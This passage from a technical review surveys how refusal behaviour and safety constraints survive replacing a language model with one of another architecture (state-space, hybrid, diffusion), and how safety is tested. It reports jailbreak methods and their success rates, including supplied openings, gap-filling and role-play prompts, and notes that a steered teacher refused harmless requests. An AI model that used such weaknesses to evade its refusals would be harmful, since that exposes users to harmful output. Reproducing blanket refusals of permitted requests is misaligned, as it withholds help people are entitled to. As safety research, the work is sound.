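| Zamba2, attention layers | Llama | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

In Falcon-Mamba, Llama's direction had about the same effect as the model's own, which gave 41.5%, and the random direction had no effect.

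The evidence is weaker for RWKV-6. The random direction raised attack success by 29.3 points, more than half of the 51.7-point rise from the carried-over direction, so a large part of the effect may come from disturbing the model in any direction. The difference between the two is still larger than chance would explain. But RWKV-6 and the 7-billion-parameter Zamba2 each have only one safety-trained version, so the researchers could not repeat the test on a second.

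In Zamba2, nearly all the effect was in the Mamba layers. Bosco and Srinivasan suggest that this is because most of the model's layers are Mamba layers, though they did not test this. If they are right, refusal in a converted hybrid may depend on whichever kind of layer is most common, and an engineer who checked only the remaining attention layers would miss most of it.

Directions carried over from state-space models also worked in transformers when the researchers used the free linear map. Under the stricter rotation test, transfer from Falcon-Mamba into Mistral mostly produced broken text, and the researchers didn't count it as evidence. The rotation test therefore supports transfer only out of transformers.

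The judge model also introduces error. Its labels matched those of two human raters on 94.8% of the answers they checked, and its mistakes were safe answers labelled harmful. Bosco and Srinivasan note that this makes their defences look weaker than they are. In the suppression test, the same bias would exaggerate the effect, although it should also raise the figures for the random control.

The experiment shows that models with different architectures can develop similar representations of refusal, but it does not show that a representation survives conversion, because none of the targets was converted from Llama or Mistral.

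### Reading the direction from a layer's fresh output

An engineer who wants to use the refusal direction in a new architecture has to decide where to estimate it. One option is the residual stream, where activations combine the current layer's contribution with those of all earlier layers. The other is the layer's output before the model adds it to the stream. In a transformer this can be the attention output, and in Falcon-Mamba it is the Mamba layer's output.

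Bosco and Srinivasan compared the two by amplifying the refusal direction during an attack that pushes the model to begin its answer by agreeing. They amplified it by the same amount within each model. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 98% of the time on both models below.

| Direction estimated from | Added to | Falcon-Mamba | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh output | Fresh output | 6% | 15% |
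| Fresh output | Residual stream | 6% | 23% |
| Residual stream | Residual stream | 100% | 48% |

The results depended heavily on where the direction was estimated and little on where it was added. In the worst case, the model produced repetitive text that the judge counted as harmful. A direction estimated from the residual stream can still work if only a small amount is added. On Llama, one such addition lowered attack success from 27.5% to 7.5% and kept the answers coherent, but adding two or three times as much made the text incoherent.

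This may be partly because the residual stream mixes refusal with other features. In Mistral, the direction that a role-play prompt adds to a request had a cosine of 0.74 with the refusal direction in the residual stream, compared with −0.11 in the attention output. Amplifying refusal in the residual stream also amplifies the role that the attacker wants the model to play.

The feed-forward output worked too, although it moves no information between positions. In a separate comparison on Mistral, amplifying a direction estimated at the feed-forward output cut attack success from 100% to zero, while amplifying one estimated at the attention output cut it only to 85%. This fits Weng and colleagues' finding about where refusal arises. Using the feed-forward output could also be convenient after a conversion that keeps the feed-forward layers, but nobody appears to have tried it.

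### What the detector adds

For everyday use, Bosco and Srinivasan combined the refusal direction with a probe that scores each prompt once. If the probe flags the prompt as harmful, the system amplifies the direction for the whole answer. Attack success fell from 98% to 5% on Falcon-Mamba, from 98% to 14% on Mistral and from 25% to zero on Llama. On Zamba2 it fell from 31.7% to zero with the direction from the attention output. On RWKV-6 it fell from 47.5% to 27.5%, but with only 40 prompts this could be chance.

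The probe is needed to prevent refusals of harmless prompts. Amplifying the direction on every prompt made Falcon-Mamba refuse 86% of safe requests that sounded harmful, compared with 12% when the probe selected the prompts.

However, amplifying the direction did no better than returning a fixed refusal whenever the same probe fired. Both stopped every attack in a direct comparison. On a harder set of harmless prompts, the undefended model refused 32.5%, the model with the amplified direction 46.3%, and the fixed rule 47.5%. An operator could therefore use the fixed rule and leave the model's activations unchanged. Bosco and Srinivasan acknowledge this, and present the amplification as a way to test where refusal is located rather than as a better defence.

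The result then depends entirely on the probe's accuracy. With one widely known role-play prompt, the RWKV-6 probe went from flagging every harmful request to flagging none, and a probe carried over from Llama missed the same requests. The probe at the hybrid's Mamba layers flagged every harmless request written in a jailbreak style, even after extra training on such requests.

Carrying a detector over does help when the new model has few labelled prompts. Bosco and Srinivasan compared a direction from Llama, estimated from many more labelled examples, with one estimated from Falcon-Mamba's few labels. They gave both approaches between 4 and 64 labelled Falcon-Mamba prompts and tested them on a kind of harm absent from the labelled data. With false alarms on 5% of harmless prompts, the Llama direction caught 74.2% of the harmful ones and the Falcon-Mamba direction caught 62.8%. The advantage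 disappeared on kinds of harm that the labelled data included.

### Why probes might carry over between models

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, give a theoretical reason to expect some transfer. Let $\gamma(x)$ be the old model's final activation vector for input $x$, and $\Lambda$ the matrix that turns it into logits. Let $\gamma_*$ and $\Lambda_*$ be the same for the new model. If the two models give identical logits for every input, then

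$$\Lambda_* \gamma_*(x) = \Lambda \gamma(x), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \gamma_*(x) = (\Lambda_*^\top \Lambda_*)^{-1} \Lambda_*^\top \Lambda\, \gamma(x) = M\gamma(x).$$

The matrix $M$ is the same for all inputs, whatever layers come before the last one. It is invertible if the two models' final activations have the same width, the old model's activations use all their dimensions, and both logit matrices have full rank. If a linear probe on the old model has weights $w$, a probe with weights $(M^{-1})^\top w$ gives exactly the same scores on the new model.

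A perfectly distilled student would therefore keep every linear probe on the last layer, even if its architecture were different. Real students only approximate their teachers, but Lee and Kondor show that when the outputs are close, the activations are also close, with an error that depends on the logit matrix. If the student matches its teacher only on ordinary prompts, however, the theorem guarantees nothing about harmful ones.

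The theorem allows any invertible matrix, including one that stretches some directions much more than others, so it doesn't predict Bosco and Srinivasan's finding that a rotation was enough. It also covers only the last layer of models with matching outputs, and their models gave different outputs. The two results therefore complement each other, but neither confirms the other.

For practical transfer, Lee and Kondor propose aligning only the part of the activations that a chosen set of probes can detect. If there are ten linear probes, two activation vectors count as the same when they get the same ten scores, so the researcher has to match at most ten dimensions instead of thousands. They report moving safety monitors from Qwen-7B to Mistral-7B without labels from Mistral. Both models are transformers, so this test doesn't involve a new token mixer.

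### Safety directions in image generators

In *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) avoided the main weakness of the rotation test by fitting their alignment map only on harmless text, about 27,000 captions and encyclopedia passages. The fitting data therefore didn't include the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts that the map was later meant to transfer.

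They took the direction itself from a language model, using 1,000 pairs of prompts, one safe and one unsafe, that described nearly the same scene. They then added it to an image generator's text encoder, the part that turns the user's prompt into vectors. The table gives the share of images that automatic detectors flagged as unsafe, on 4,703 prompts likely to produce such images. FID measures how much the generated images differ statistically from a reference set, and lower is better. The transferred directions came from Llama-3.1-8B.

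| Direction added | Flux1-Schnell: unsafe | FID | Z-Image-Turbo: unsafe | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 29.2 | 30.4% | 31.7 |
| Target's own | 8.5% | 35.3 | 9.1% | 42.1 |
| Random | 28.1% | 31.8 | 17.1% | 45.8 |
| From Llama, free linear map | 11.0% | 35.5 | 10.5% | 42.2 |
| From Llama, rotation | 3.8% | 34.4 | 0.2% | 73.5 |

On Flux1-Schnell, the carried-over directions were about as effective as one estimated with unsafe prompts on the target, and the random direction did very little. This supports the idea that harmful content has a similar place in different models' representations. On Z-Image-Turbo, the random direction alone removed nearly half of the unsafe images, and the rotation's near-perfect score came with a severe loss of quality. Such a loss can itself reduce the number of unsafe images, because the generator stops following the prompt.

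The free map gave nearly the same results as the target's own direction on both generators, even though it was fitted without harmful examples. Free maps therefore look more trustworthy than the stretching example suggests, as long as the researcher leaves harmful prompts out of the fitting.

However, these generators do not refuse requests. Poppi and colleagues transferred a direction that points from unsafe descriptions to safe ones, which concerns recognising harm and provides little evidence about declining a request.

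### Recognising harm without refusing

Bosco and Srinivasan found that Codestral-Mamba-7B, a programming model with little safety training, rarely refused, even though a probe on its Mamba layers separated harmful from harmless prompts perfectly. Amplifying the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless prompts never made it refuse. Small increases had no effect, and larger ones garbled the text.

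A distilled student that saw few refusals in training could also get a perfect probe score yet fail to refuse, so an engineer still has to test whether a new model refuses.

### Refusal when text can appear in any order

A model can also keep its refusals but lose the left-to-right generation they depend on. Left-to-right models usually refuse with an opening phrase such as "I'm sorry", and the rest of the answer follows from it. Qi and colleagues found that safety training mostly affects these first few tokens. A diffusion language model, such as those Peng and colleagues made from Qwen3, can fill in the middle or end of an answer first. An attacker can also supply a partly written answer and leave the model to fill in the gaps.

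In *A2D*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) measured how long the effect of safety training lasts during an answer from LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model. They took 150 harmful prompts with harmful answers from LLaDA's base model and revealed the answers one token at a time. At each step, they calculated the KL divergence between the predictions of the safety-trained model and those of the base model. The predictions differed strongly at first but quickly became similar. This pattern held whether they revealed the tokens from left to right, in random order, or by the model's confidence.

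Their remedy, A2D, trains the model to stop wherever harmful text appears. As in other diffusion training, the model predicts randomly hidden tokens. If $H$ is the set of hidden positions and $z$ the prompt with the partly hidden answer, the loss is, apart from scaling,

$$L = -\sum_{i \in H} \log q(t_i \mid z),$$

where $q$ is the model's predicted probability. For a harmless answer, the target $t_i$ is the original token. For a harmful one, the target at every hidden position is the marker that ends a text. In a harmful answer of 200 tokens with 60% hidden, for example, the model learns to predict the end marker at about 120 places.

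The hidden positions are random, so the model learns to stop anywhere in the answer. The share of hidden tokens also varies from nearly none to all, so the model learns to stop at any stage. Jeung and colleagues used 30,000 examples to give this training to models that developers had already trained to refuse. The harmless part of the data included refusals of harmful prompts, to preserve the model's ordinary refusals.

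The table compares A2D with conventional refusal training and with a method that learns from preferred and rejected answers. The first three numeric columns are attack success rates on HarmBench, and the last two are scores on general and math benchmarks.

| Model | Added training | Plain request | Opening supplied | Gaps to fill | General | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | None | 14.6% | 69.6% | 82.9% | 66.6 | 41.4 |
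| | Refusals | 5.0% | 65.8% | 79.6% | 66.2 | 37.0 |
| | Preferences | 2.5% | 9.0% | 45.0% | 66.5 | 40.5 |
| | A2D | 2.1% | 1.9% | 1.3% | 66.2 | 40.6 |
| Dream | None | 0.2% | 64.0% | 84.4% | 63.0 | 57.2 |
| | Refusals | 0.0% | 34.4% | 85.4% | 62.0 | 46.9 |
| | Preferences | 0.0% | 12.7% | 68.1% | 62.9 | 56.2 |
| | A2D | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 62.2 | 55.9 |

Dream is more relevant to architecture replacement because its developers started from the weights of Qwen2.5, a left-to-right transformer. It refused almost every plain request. When attackers supplied an answer with gaps to fill in, it complied 84.4% of the time, and more training on refusals didn't help. An operator who tested it only with plain requests would miss this weakness.

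The experiment does not show how much of Qwen2.5's refusal behaviour Dream retained, since Dream had further instruction training. The comparison between methods is also uneven, because only A2D trained the model to stop inside harmful answers and the preference method used a different dataset.

A2D kept the gap-filling attack's success rate at or below 3.8% in all five writing orders that Jeung and colleagues tried, on all three of their models. The order still mattered against an attack that repeatedly rewords the request. With A2D, that attack succeeded against LLaDA 22.5% of the time when the model wrote from left to right and 8.8% when it wrote from right to left. A developer who changes the writing order to gain speed should therefore repeat the safety tests.

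A2D caused no refusals on XSTest, a set of safe prompts that sound harmful. On 70 long prompts of a similar kind, the results varied by model. The share LLaDA answered fell from 55.7% to 47.1% after A2D, a loss of six prompts, while the share answered by a newer version of LLaDA rose from 45.7% to 54.3%. Dream answered only 14.3% before A2D and 12.9% after it, so most of its over-refusal predated A2D.

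## Methods for keeping safety constraints through a replacement

A developer can build a safety constraint into the new model during training, attach it as a separate set of weights, or keep it outside the model. This choice largely determines how much work it takes to move to a new architecture.

| Method | What it needs from the old model | What to redo for a new architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals in the training data | Its refusals, unless others are available | The training |
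| Reasoning about safety | Nothing, unless it acts as the teacher | The training and the search for prompts that defeat the new model |
| Teacher steered towards refusal | An existing ability to refuse | The refusal direction, the list of safety tokens and the training |
| Reusable adapter | A safe and a weakened copy | Everything, if the weight matrices differ |
| Weight translator | Pairs of safe and unsafe adapters | Everything |
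| Filter or guard outside the model | Nothing, if it ignores activations | Only the tests |

The training and adapter experiments below all used transformers, so their results may not hold for a new kind of layer. The drone example is the only one in which researchers changed a network's architecture and left the safety constraint in place.

### Refusals in the training data

The simplest method is to mix harmful requests and refusals into the new model's training data. The old model can write the refusals, so the developer doesn't need the original safety data.

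In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) measured how much such examples help a model that has no refusals of its own. They trained adapters for professional fields such as medicine and law on seven base models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families. Models trained on professional data alone fulfilled 69.8% of harmful requests. Mixing in safety data reduced this to 1.4% and lowered scores on professional questions by 2.8 points on average. A state-space student that starts from random weights would resemble these base models in having no refusals of its own.

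Training on a mix of safety and helpfulness examples can weaken a model that already refuses harmful requests. In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) tested a form of preference training that used equal parts of each. Over seven sets of harmful prompts, it raised the average attack success rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 3.8% to 15.8% and that of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 4.6% to 8.9%. A developer should therefore measure how often a converted model still refuses harmful requests before adding more safety data.

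Refusal examples should probably also match the new model's input format. Li, Sovrano and colleagues found that after Llama-3-8B learned to read encoded text from harmless examples alone, it gave harmful answers to 40.3% of encoded harmful requests but only 1.7% of unencoded ones. In a replacement, the new format might be a different chat template or the partly filled answers that a diffusion model completes.

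### Teaching a small model to reason about safety

Students trained on short refusals often still answer disguised harmful requests. Deliberative alignment, which teaches the student to reason about a safety policy before answering, works better against these requests but also makes answers to harmless ones longer. In *EASE*, Shi, Wang and colleagues limit the reasoning to requests that need it. They used DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter distillation of R1 as the teacher, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the Qwen2.5 chat models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters as students.

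The student was first trained by deliberative alignment on 10,000 harmful prompts. The original student was then given 10,000 disguised harmful prompts, and 1,500 of those it answered were selected. The student learned to reason before responding to these, and to respond directly to 1,000 plain harmful requests and 1,750 ordinary tasks.

The table gives attack success on the disguised prompts of WildJailbreak and the average length of answers to HellaSwag, a harmless commonsense test.

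| Student | Measure | Before | Short refusals | Reasoning on every request | Selective reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Attack success | 42.8% | 23.3% | 11.7% | 6.9% |
| | Tokens per answer | 29 | 30 | 317 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Attack success | 46.7% | 18.5% | 11.2% | 5.4% |
| | Tokens per answer | 37 | 27 | 331 | 35 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Attack success | 32.5% | 12.7% | 11.1% | 3.4% |
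| | Tokens per answer | 27 | 29 | 340 | 33 |

Selective reasoning lowered MMLU scores by between 0.4 and 1.1 points and hardly changed the GSM8K maths scores. Training on short refusals lowered Llama's GSM8K score by 4 points.

The lower attack success in the last column probably comes mostly from a better teacher. When Shi and colleagues let their own 1.5-billion-parameter student reason about every request, its attack success was 6.5%, close to the complete method's 6.9% and well below the 11.7% of ordinary deliberative alignment. Selecting prompts mainly saved computation, but the selection had to be based on the student's failures, because attack success rose to 10.2% when they chose the prompts at random.

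They had picked the teacher by comparing six candidates. Models trained to reason taught the student better than ordinary chat models did, and the 14-billion-parameter distillation of R1 did better than a 32-billion-parameter one or R1 itself. With only 250 prompts, each safety rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the exact ranking is uncertain. Pathmanathan and Huang also found that a larger teacher could produce a less safe student. The old model may therefore be a poor safety teacher for a much smaller replacement, even if its own answers are very safe.

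The results share a weakness with Pathmanathan and Huang's because the same Llama Guard model filtered the training answers, chose the difficult prompts and graded the final test. The students never used safety reasoning on three ordinary benchmarks. However, those benchmarks contain no harmless requests that sound harmful, so over-refusal remains unmeasured.

A developer could reuse the teacher's reasoning for a student of any architecture, but would have to run the new student to find which prompts defeat it. The method assumes that the student already refuses plain harmful requests, so the developer needs to first restore any refusals that a conversion has damaged.

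### Distilling from a teacher steered towards refusal

SafeSteer uses a copy of the model as the teacher. Li, An and colleagues compute the model's refusal direction from 160 harmful and 160 harmless instructions and add it to the copy's residual stream at one layer, for every token. The steered copy refuses nearly everything. For example, a steered Qwen2.5-7B refused to explain how to clean a showerhead, on the grounds that it was unsafe.

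Telling the copy to be safe in a system prompt produced a weaker teacher than steering it did. Qwen2.5-7B still fulfilled 4.5% of harmful requests with the prompt, but none when steered.

A student that copied the steered teacher completely would be useless, so training compares the two on only 50 tokens. To choose them, the researchers have the teacher write eight refusals to each of the 160 harmless instructions. At each of the first few positions (seven for Qwen models, five for Llama), they calculate for every token $v$

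$$\Delta(v) = \log\frac{p_t(v)}{p_0(v)},$$

where $p_t$ is the steered teacher's probability and $p_0$ the original model's. The 200 tokens with the largest values receive one vote each, and the 50 tokens with the most votes over all positions become the safety set $S$. Voting prevents a single extreme value from deciding the list. If only the first position counts, the list mostly contains openings such as "Sorry". Later positions add words that give a reason, such as "illegal" and "harmful".

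The student starts as an unsteered copy of the model and writes eight answers to each of 100 harmful prompts. At each position, training minimises the part of the reverse KL divergence that comes from the safety tokens:

$$L = \sum_{v \in S} p_s(v)\,\log\frac{p_s(v)}{p_t(v)},$$

where $p_s$ is the student's probability. The researchers use no general training data and make one pass over the 100 prompts, in batches of four.

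Leaving out the other tokens changes what the student learns. The full divergence is lowest when student and teacher agree exactly. With the partial sum, the student can move probability to tokens outside $S$ without any penalty, so each term reaches its minimum separately. The derivative of a term is $\log(p_s/p_t) + 1$, which is zero at

$$p_s = \frac{p_t}{e} \approx 0.37\,p_t .$$

If the teacher begins with "Sorry" 90% of the time, the loss is lowest when the student does so 33% of the time. Training raises the rate for a student that starts at 10%, but would lower it for one that starts at 80%. The loss therefore transfers only part of the teacher's tendency to refuse, and longer training might weaken refusals in a student that already refuses consistently.

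Rescaling the probabilities so that they sum to one within $S$ removes this effect. With rescaling, Qwen2.5-7B's average attack success fell further, from 1.5% to 0.2%, but its average capability score also fell, from 69.2 to 66.1.

The table gives the main results without rescaling. Attack success is the average over seven sets of harmful prompts, and capability is the average over five benchmarks of knowledge, instruction following, maths and programming. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token, and at temperature 1 it samples.

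| Model | Attack success, temperature 0 | Capability, temperature 0 | Capability, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.9% to 0.9% | 71.7 to 71.4 | 71.3 to 71.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.6% to 1.5% | 68.9 to 69.2 | 68.5 to 67.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3% to 4.1% | 63.6 to 62.9 | 60.1 to 55.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8% to 3.5% | 63.6 to 63.2 | 60.2 to 60.1 |

The Qwen models became clearly safer with little loss of capability, and Llama-3-8B hardly changed. Llama-3.2-3B lost 4.5 points of capability at temperature 1, and its score on competition maths problems fell from 35.4% to 23.8%. The claim that the method eliminates the capability loss from safety training is therefore too strong, at least for small models. All four models were already fairly safe, so these results don't show whether the method could repair a model that had lost most of its refusals.

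Li, An and colleagues found no over-refusal when they tested the students on 805 ordinary instructions, so the students did not copy the teacher's blanket refusals. Safe requests that sound harmful would be a harder test.

The list of tokens needs checking for every new model. When the researchers built it from the original Llama-3-8B's answers instead of the steered copy's, it consisted mainly of paragraph breaks. The student learned to insert blank lines where it should have refused, and the success rate of JailbreakBench attacks against it rose from 1% to 75%.

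A developer could steer the converted model itself, provided that it can still refuse. A model with as little refusal behaviour as Codestral-Mamba would be useless as a teacher. The developer might also have to estimate the steering direction from a layer's own output instead of the residual stream, as in Falcon-Mamba.

The steered original model might be a better teacher, though nobody appears to have tried this. Its refusals would be intact, and it could score the converted model's answers token by token, since the two normally share a vocabulary. The developer would have to keep the original model only until training ended.

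### Safety in portable weights

Repeating safety training after every update is expensive, so some researchers store refusal behavior in a separate adapter that they can attach to many models. *SafeGene* (Wang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) starts with a safe model and a copy with deliberately weakened safety, then trains an adapter to make the weakened copy behave like the safe one. The training loss has terms for giving safe answers to harmful prompts, matching the safe model's probabilities, and preserving ordinary answers to harmless prompts.

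They then keep the adapter only in layers that respond more strongly to harmful prompts than to harmless ones. On Qwen2.5-7B, keeping 70% of the layers worked best. To attach the adapter to a model fine-tuned for some task, they add

$$\Delta W^{(\ell)} = \alpha_\ell\, B^{(\ell)} A^{(\ell)}$$

to the weights of each selected layer $\ell$. The matrices $A$ and $B$ stay fixed, and only the number $\alpha_\ell$ changes. In a model with 28 layers, about 20 numbers remain to be trained on a few examples.

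Across five models and four tasks, fine-tuning raised average attack success from 32.2% to 39.9%, and the adapter lowered it to 28.4%. Task accuracy was 90.1% before and after adding the adapter. On Qwen2.5-7B, retraining the $\alpha$ values accounted for only 1 to 1.5 points of the reduction on one safety test, so most of the benefit came from the reused matrices. But the four tasks require short labels, such as the topic of a news story or the sentiment of a review, so good accuracy on them is weak evidence about longer answers or over-refusal.

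The adapter needs a compatible architecture because its product $BA$ must have the same dimensions as the matrix it modifies. A 4,096 by 4,096 update can't be added to a 4,096 by 8,192 matrix, and a state-space layer may have no counterpart to the query matrix.

Transferring an adapter to another model requires matching dimensions, but this alone is not enough. Separately trained models use different coordinates for their activations, so an adapter trained in one would make an essentially arbitrary change in the other.

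A converted model is the most promising exception, because its feed-forward matrices keep their dimensions and start out with the same coordinates as the original's. Refusal seems to arise mainly in these layers, so a safety adapter restricted to them might still work after the developer replaces the token mixer. It would probably work less well the more the developer retrained the feed-forward weights. Wang, Kou and colleagues leave transfer between different architectures to future work.

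Arazzi and colleagues address the case of a user who downloads an adapter but has neither its training data nor any safety data. Their method, Neural Weight Translation, trains a network called a translator to take the weights of an unsafe adapter and produce weights like those the adapter would have had if its developer had included safety data. The translator learns from pairs of adapters that differ only in whether their training included safety data.

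A single fixed correction would not work, because the difference between the unsafe and safe versions pointed in almost unrelated directions from one professional field to another. The researchers therefore combine a cautious translator, which stays close to the original adapter, with an aggressive one. If $C$ and $G$ are their outputs for one matrix, the result is

$$W_{\text{new}} = C + g\,(G - C),$$

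and a small network chooses $g$ between 0 and 1 from statistics of the matrix. Its training loss adds the squared distance from the cautious output to the squared distance from the safe adapter $W_{\text{safe}}$, so the best value is

$$g = \frac{\langle W_{\text{safe}} - C,\; G - C\rangle}{2\,\lVert G - C\rVert^2} .$$

If the aggressive translator reproduces the safe adapter perfectly, $g = 0.5$ and the combination goes only halfway to the safe adapter. The method loses some safety to preserve the adapter's expertise.

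The table shows the trade-off for two Llama base models. Llama Guard judged attack success, and capability is the change in accuracy on professional questions compared with the unsafe adapter.

| Version of the adapter | Llama-3.1-8B: attack success | Capability | Llama-3.1-70B: attack success | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 66.9% | – | 65.8% | – |
| Trained with safety data | 0.1% | −6.9 | 0.2% | −4.4 |
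| Cautious translator | 18.7% | −3.9 | 41.8% | +0.6 |
| Aggressive translator | 24.1% | −34.4 | 4.0% | −20.6 |
| Combination | 7.2% | −8.8 | 17.0% | −0.6 |

The combination lowered attack success from about 70% to 13% and lowered capability by 3.7 points, averaged over seven base models and three ways of judging the answers. The aggressive translator alone lowered capability by 23 points. Arazzi and colleagues attribute this loss to over-refusal rather than false answers, since the models began declining legitimate professional questions.

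The translator has a separate network for each matrix size in the base model, so it has no network for sizes that were absent from its training. It also learned its corrections from adapters for one set of base weights, so a new base model needs a new translator even if the matrix sizes match. Whoever builds it must first train a new collection of safe and unsafe adapters. For their collection, the researchers used ten datasets in each of eight fields.

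A developer with enough data to do this for a new architecture could get better results by including safety examples in the model's own training (second row of the table). Weight translation makes more sense for people who download adapters for a base model that already has a translator.

### A safety filter around a replaceable controller

A constraint outside the model doesn't depend on the model's weights. In robotics, for example, a filter can check each action before a machine carries it out. *ParallelCBF* (Ma, Yang and Lu, 2026) presents software for training drone controllers behind such a filter. The controller, a neural network, proposes each action, and the filter changes any that would bring the drone too close to an obstacle.

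The filter uses control barrier functions, which are positive when the drone is safe and zero at the limit of safety. If $r$ is the drone's position relative to an obstacle, $R$ the smallest distance that avoids a collision, and $D(v)$ an extra margin for braking at speed $v$, the two functions are

$$h_{\text{hard}} = \lVert r\rVert^2 - R^2, \qquad h_{\text{soft}} = \lVert r\rVert - R - D(v).$$

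Given the controller's proposed action $u_{\text{nom}}$, the filter solves

$$\min_u\ \tfrac12\lVert u - u_{\text{nom}}\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h_{\text{hard}} + \alpha h_{\text{hard}} \ge 0,\quad \dot h_{\text{soft}} + \alpha h_{\text{soft}} \ge 0,$$

where a dot means the rate of change over time and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The solution is the safe action closest to the proposed one. Each condition lets $h$ shrink, but more slowly as it nears zero. If the condition holds at all times, then

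$$h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t},$$

so a drone that starts in a safe position stays in one.

Suppose the drone is flying straight at an obstacle, the action is its speed, $R$ is 1 metre, the braking margin is fixed at 0.5 metres, and $\alpha$ is 1 per second. At a distance of 2 metres, $h_{\text{hard}}$ is 3 and falls by 4 for every metre per second of approach, so the hard condition allows up to 0.75 metres per second, while the soft condition allows only 0.5. The filter reduces a controller output of 2 metres per second to 0.5 and leaves an output of 0.3 unchanged.

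This calculation does not involve the network that proposed the action. The software's interface accepts controllers with or without internal memory, so the same filter works with a recurrent network, a Mamba model or a transformer.

Ma and colleagues describe a run in which they had to change the controller. They trained it to imitate 31,415 recorded episodes of obstacle avoidance. The first training step ended with a loss of 0.0595, but the controller then failed a test in which it had to act on its own. The researchers had set the pass mark in advance, and the software stopped the run automatically. They traced the failure to the controller's lack of capacity and changed its design, leaving the filter and the monitoring code unchanged.

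The run also shows that the filter doesn't ensure the drone completes its task. A drone that hovers in one place never hits a fixed obstacle, but it doesn't reach its destination either. The filter can keep a poor controller safe by constantly overriding it, and the earlier controller had a low imitation loss even though it couldn't do its job. The operator therefore still has to test whether the new controller can perform the task.

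The mathematical guarantee holds only if the filter's model of the world is right. The filter needs the obstacle's true position and size, and the drone has to carry out the chosen action with no more delay than the margin allows. In the example above, the soft condition keeps the measured distance at 1.5 metres or more. If the sensor overestimates the distance by 0.6 metres, the true distance can fall to 0.9 metres, and the drone hits the obstacle even though the filter has satisfied every condition.

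A replacement controller can expose such errors, for instance by flying faster or closer to obstacles than the old one. Evidence for the filter is still limited. The first public release contains only a two-dimensional toy world with one round obstacle. Its automated tests check the filter on about a thousand random configurations. This is good evidence that the code follows the formula, but not that the formula fits a real drone.

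### Why refusal has no comparable condition

To build such a filter for a language model, a developer would need a function $h$ that is positive for every harmless text and zero at the boundary of harm. A drone's filter can use distance for this, but whether a text is harmful depends on what it enables a reader to do. The same chemical instructions may be routine in a laboratory and dangerous elsewhere. A user can also divide a harmful request into several questions with harmless answers.

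The other parts of the calculation are also missing for text. The laws of motion give the rate at which an action changes the distance to an obstacle, but there is no known equation for how fast the next word changes the harm done by an answer. The filter corrects an unsafe action by finding the nearest safe one, but the text nearest to a harmful answer may differ from it by one word and be just as harmful.

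A developer can train a classifier to estimate harm and use its score in place of $h$. The filter could then guarantee only that every answer scores below some threshold, and how much harm got through would depend on the classifier's mistakes.

### Guard models

A guard model is a classifier that checks requests, answers or both for harmful content. If it reads only text, an operator can keep it when the main model changes. However, it adds computation and blocks some harmless answers, even if the main model never over-refuses.

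A guard reduces the effect of lost refusals but doesn't remove it. Suppose the old model fulfils 10% of harmful requests and the guard blocks 90% of the harmful answers, so 1% of harmful requests succeed. If the new model fulfils 40%, the same guard lets 4% succeed. If the new model also words its answers in ways that cause the guard to block only 70% of the harmful ones, 12% succeed. An operator should therefore test the guard again on the new model's answers.

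Sometimes the operator wants to move the guard to a different architecture, perhaps to make it cheaper to run. This is easier to check than moving a chat model's own refusal behaviour, because the operator can run the old and new guards on the same stored texts and count the disagreements. The developer can also reuse the labelled examples that trained the old guard.

Attack success rates can differ greatly between judges. Wang, Kou and colleagues graded the answers of Qwen2.5-7B with two judges. With Beaver-dam-7B, a moderation model, the average attack success rate on three safety tests was 31.7% for the original model, 42.9% after fine-tuning and 32.5% with the safety adapter. With Qwen3.5-Flash, on a sample of 2,400 prompts, they counted 56, 80 and 11 successful attacks, respectively, so the highest rate was about 3%.

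Both judges rated the model less safe after fine-tuning and safer with the adapter. By the first judge's verdicts, the adapter roughly restored the original level of safety. By the second's, attacks succeeded about a fifth as often as they had before fine-tuning. Qwen3.5 is one of the newer designs that replace some or all of their attention, but the two judges also differ in their training and instructions, so the architecture may have nothing to do with the disagreement.

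An operator who switched guards from one of these models to the other would block a very different number of answers, even if the chat model stayed the same. Changing the guard and the chat model at the same time would make it hard to tell which caused the difference.

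## Testing a replacement model against the one it replaces

Before an operator retires a model, a tester can give the old and new models the same prompts and compare their answers one by one, because comparing only average scores can miss a large change.

Suppose the old and new models each refuse 970 of 1,000 harmful requests. Both have an attack success rate of 3%, but they fail on different requests:

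| | New model refuses | New model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Old model refused | 950 | 20 |
| Old model answered | 20 | 10 |

The new model answers 20 requests that the old one refused and refuses 20 that the old one answered, so the averages match. If the old model refused all 50 requests about explosives, and the 20 newly answered requests are all in that group, then attack success in the group has risen from zero to 40%.

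### Two ways to count negative flips

The 20 lost refusals are negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) defined the negative flip rate as the number of negative flips divided by the total number of test items. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides the number of negative flips by only the number of items the old model got right. In the example, the two rates are 20/1,000 (2.00%) and 20/970 (2.06%).

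The choice of definition matters more when the old model is often wrong. Sheng and Lu gave Llama-3-8B and its successor, Llama-3.1-8B, 3,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. Accuracy fell by only 0.6 points, but the new model failed 277 of the 951 questions the old model had answered correctly. That is 29.1% by their definition, which counts only the questions the old model got right, and 9.2% by the earlier one, which counts all the questions. Since accuracy fell so little, about 259 answers must have changed from wrong to right.

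A more accurate replacement has fewer chances to produce negative flips. To allow for this, Yan and colleagues divide their rate by the one they would expect if the two models' mistakes were unrelated:

$$\text{relative rate} = \frac{\text{negative flips} / \text{all items}}{(1-e_{\text{old}})\,e_{\text{new}}},$$

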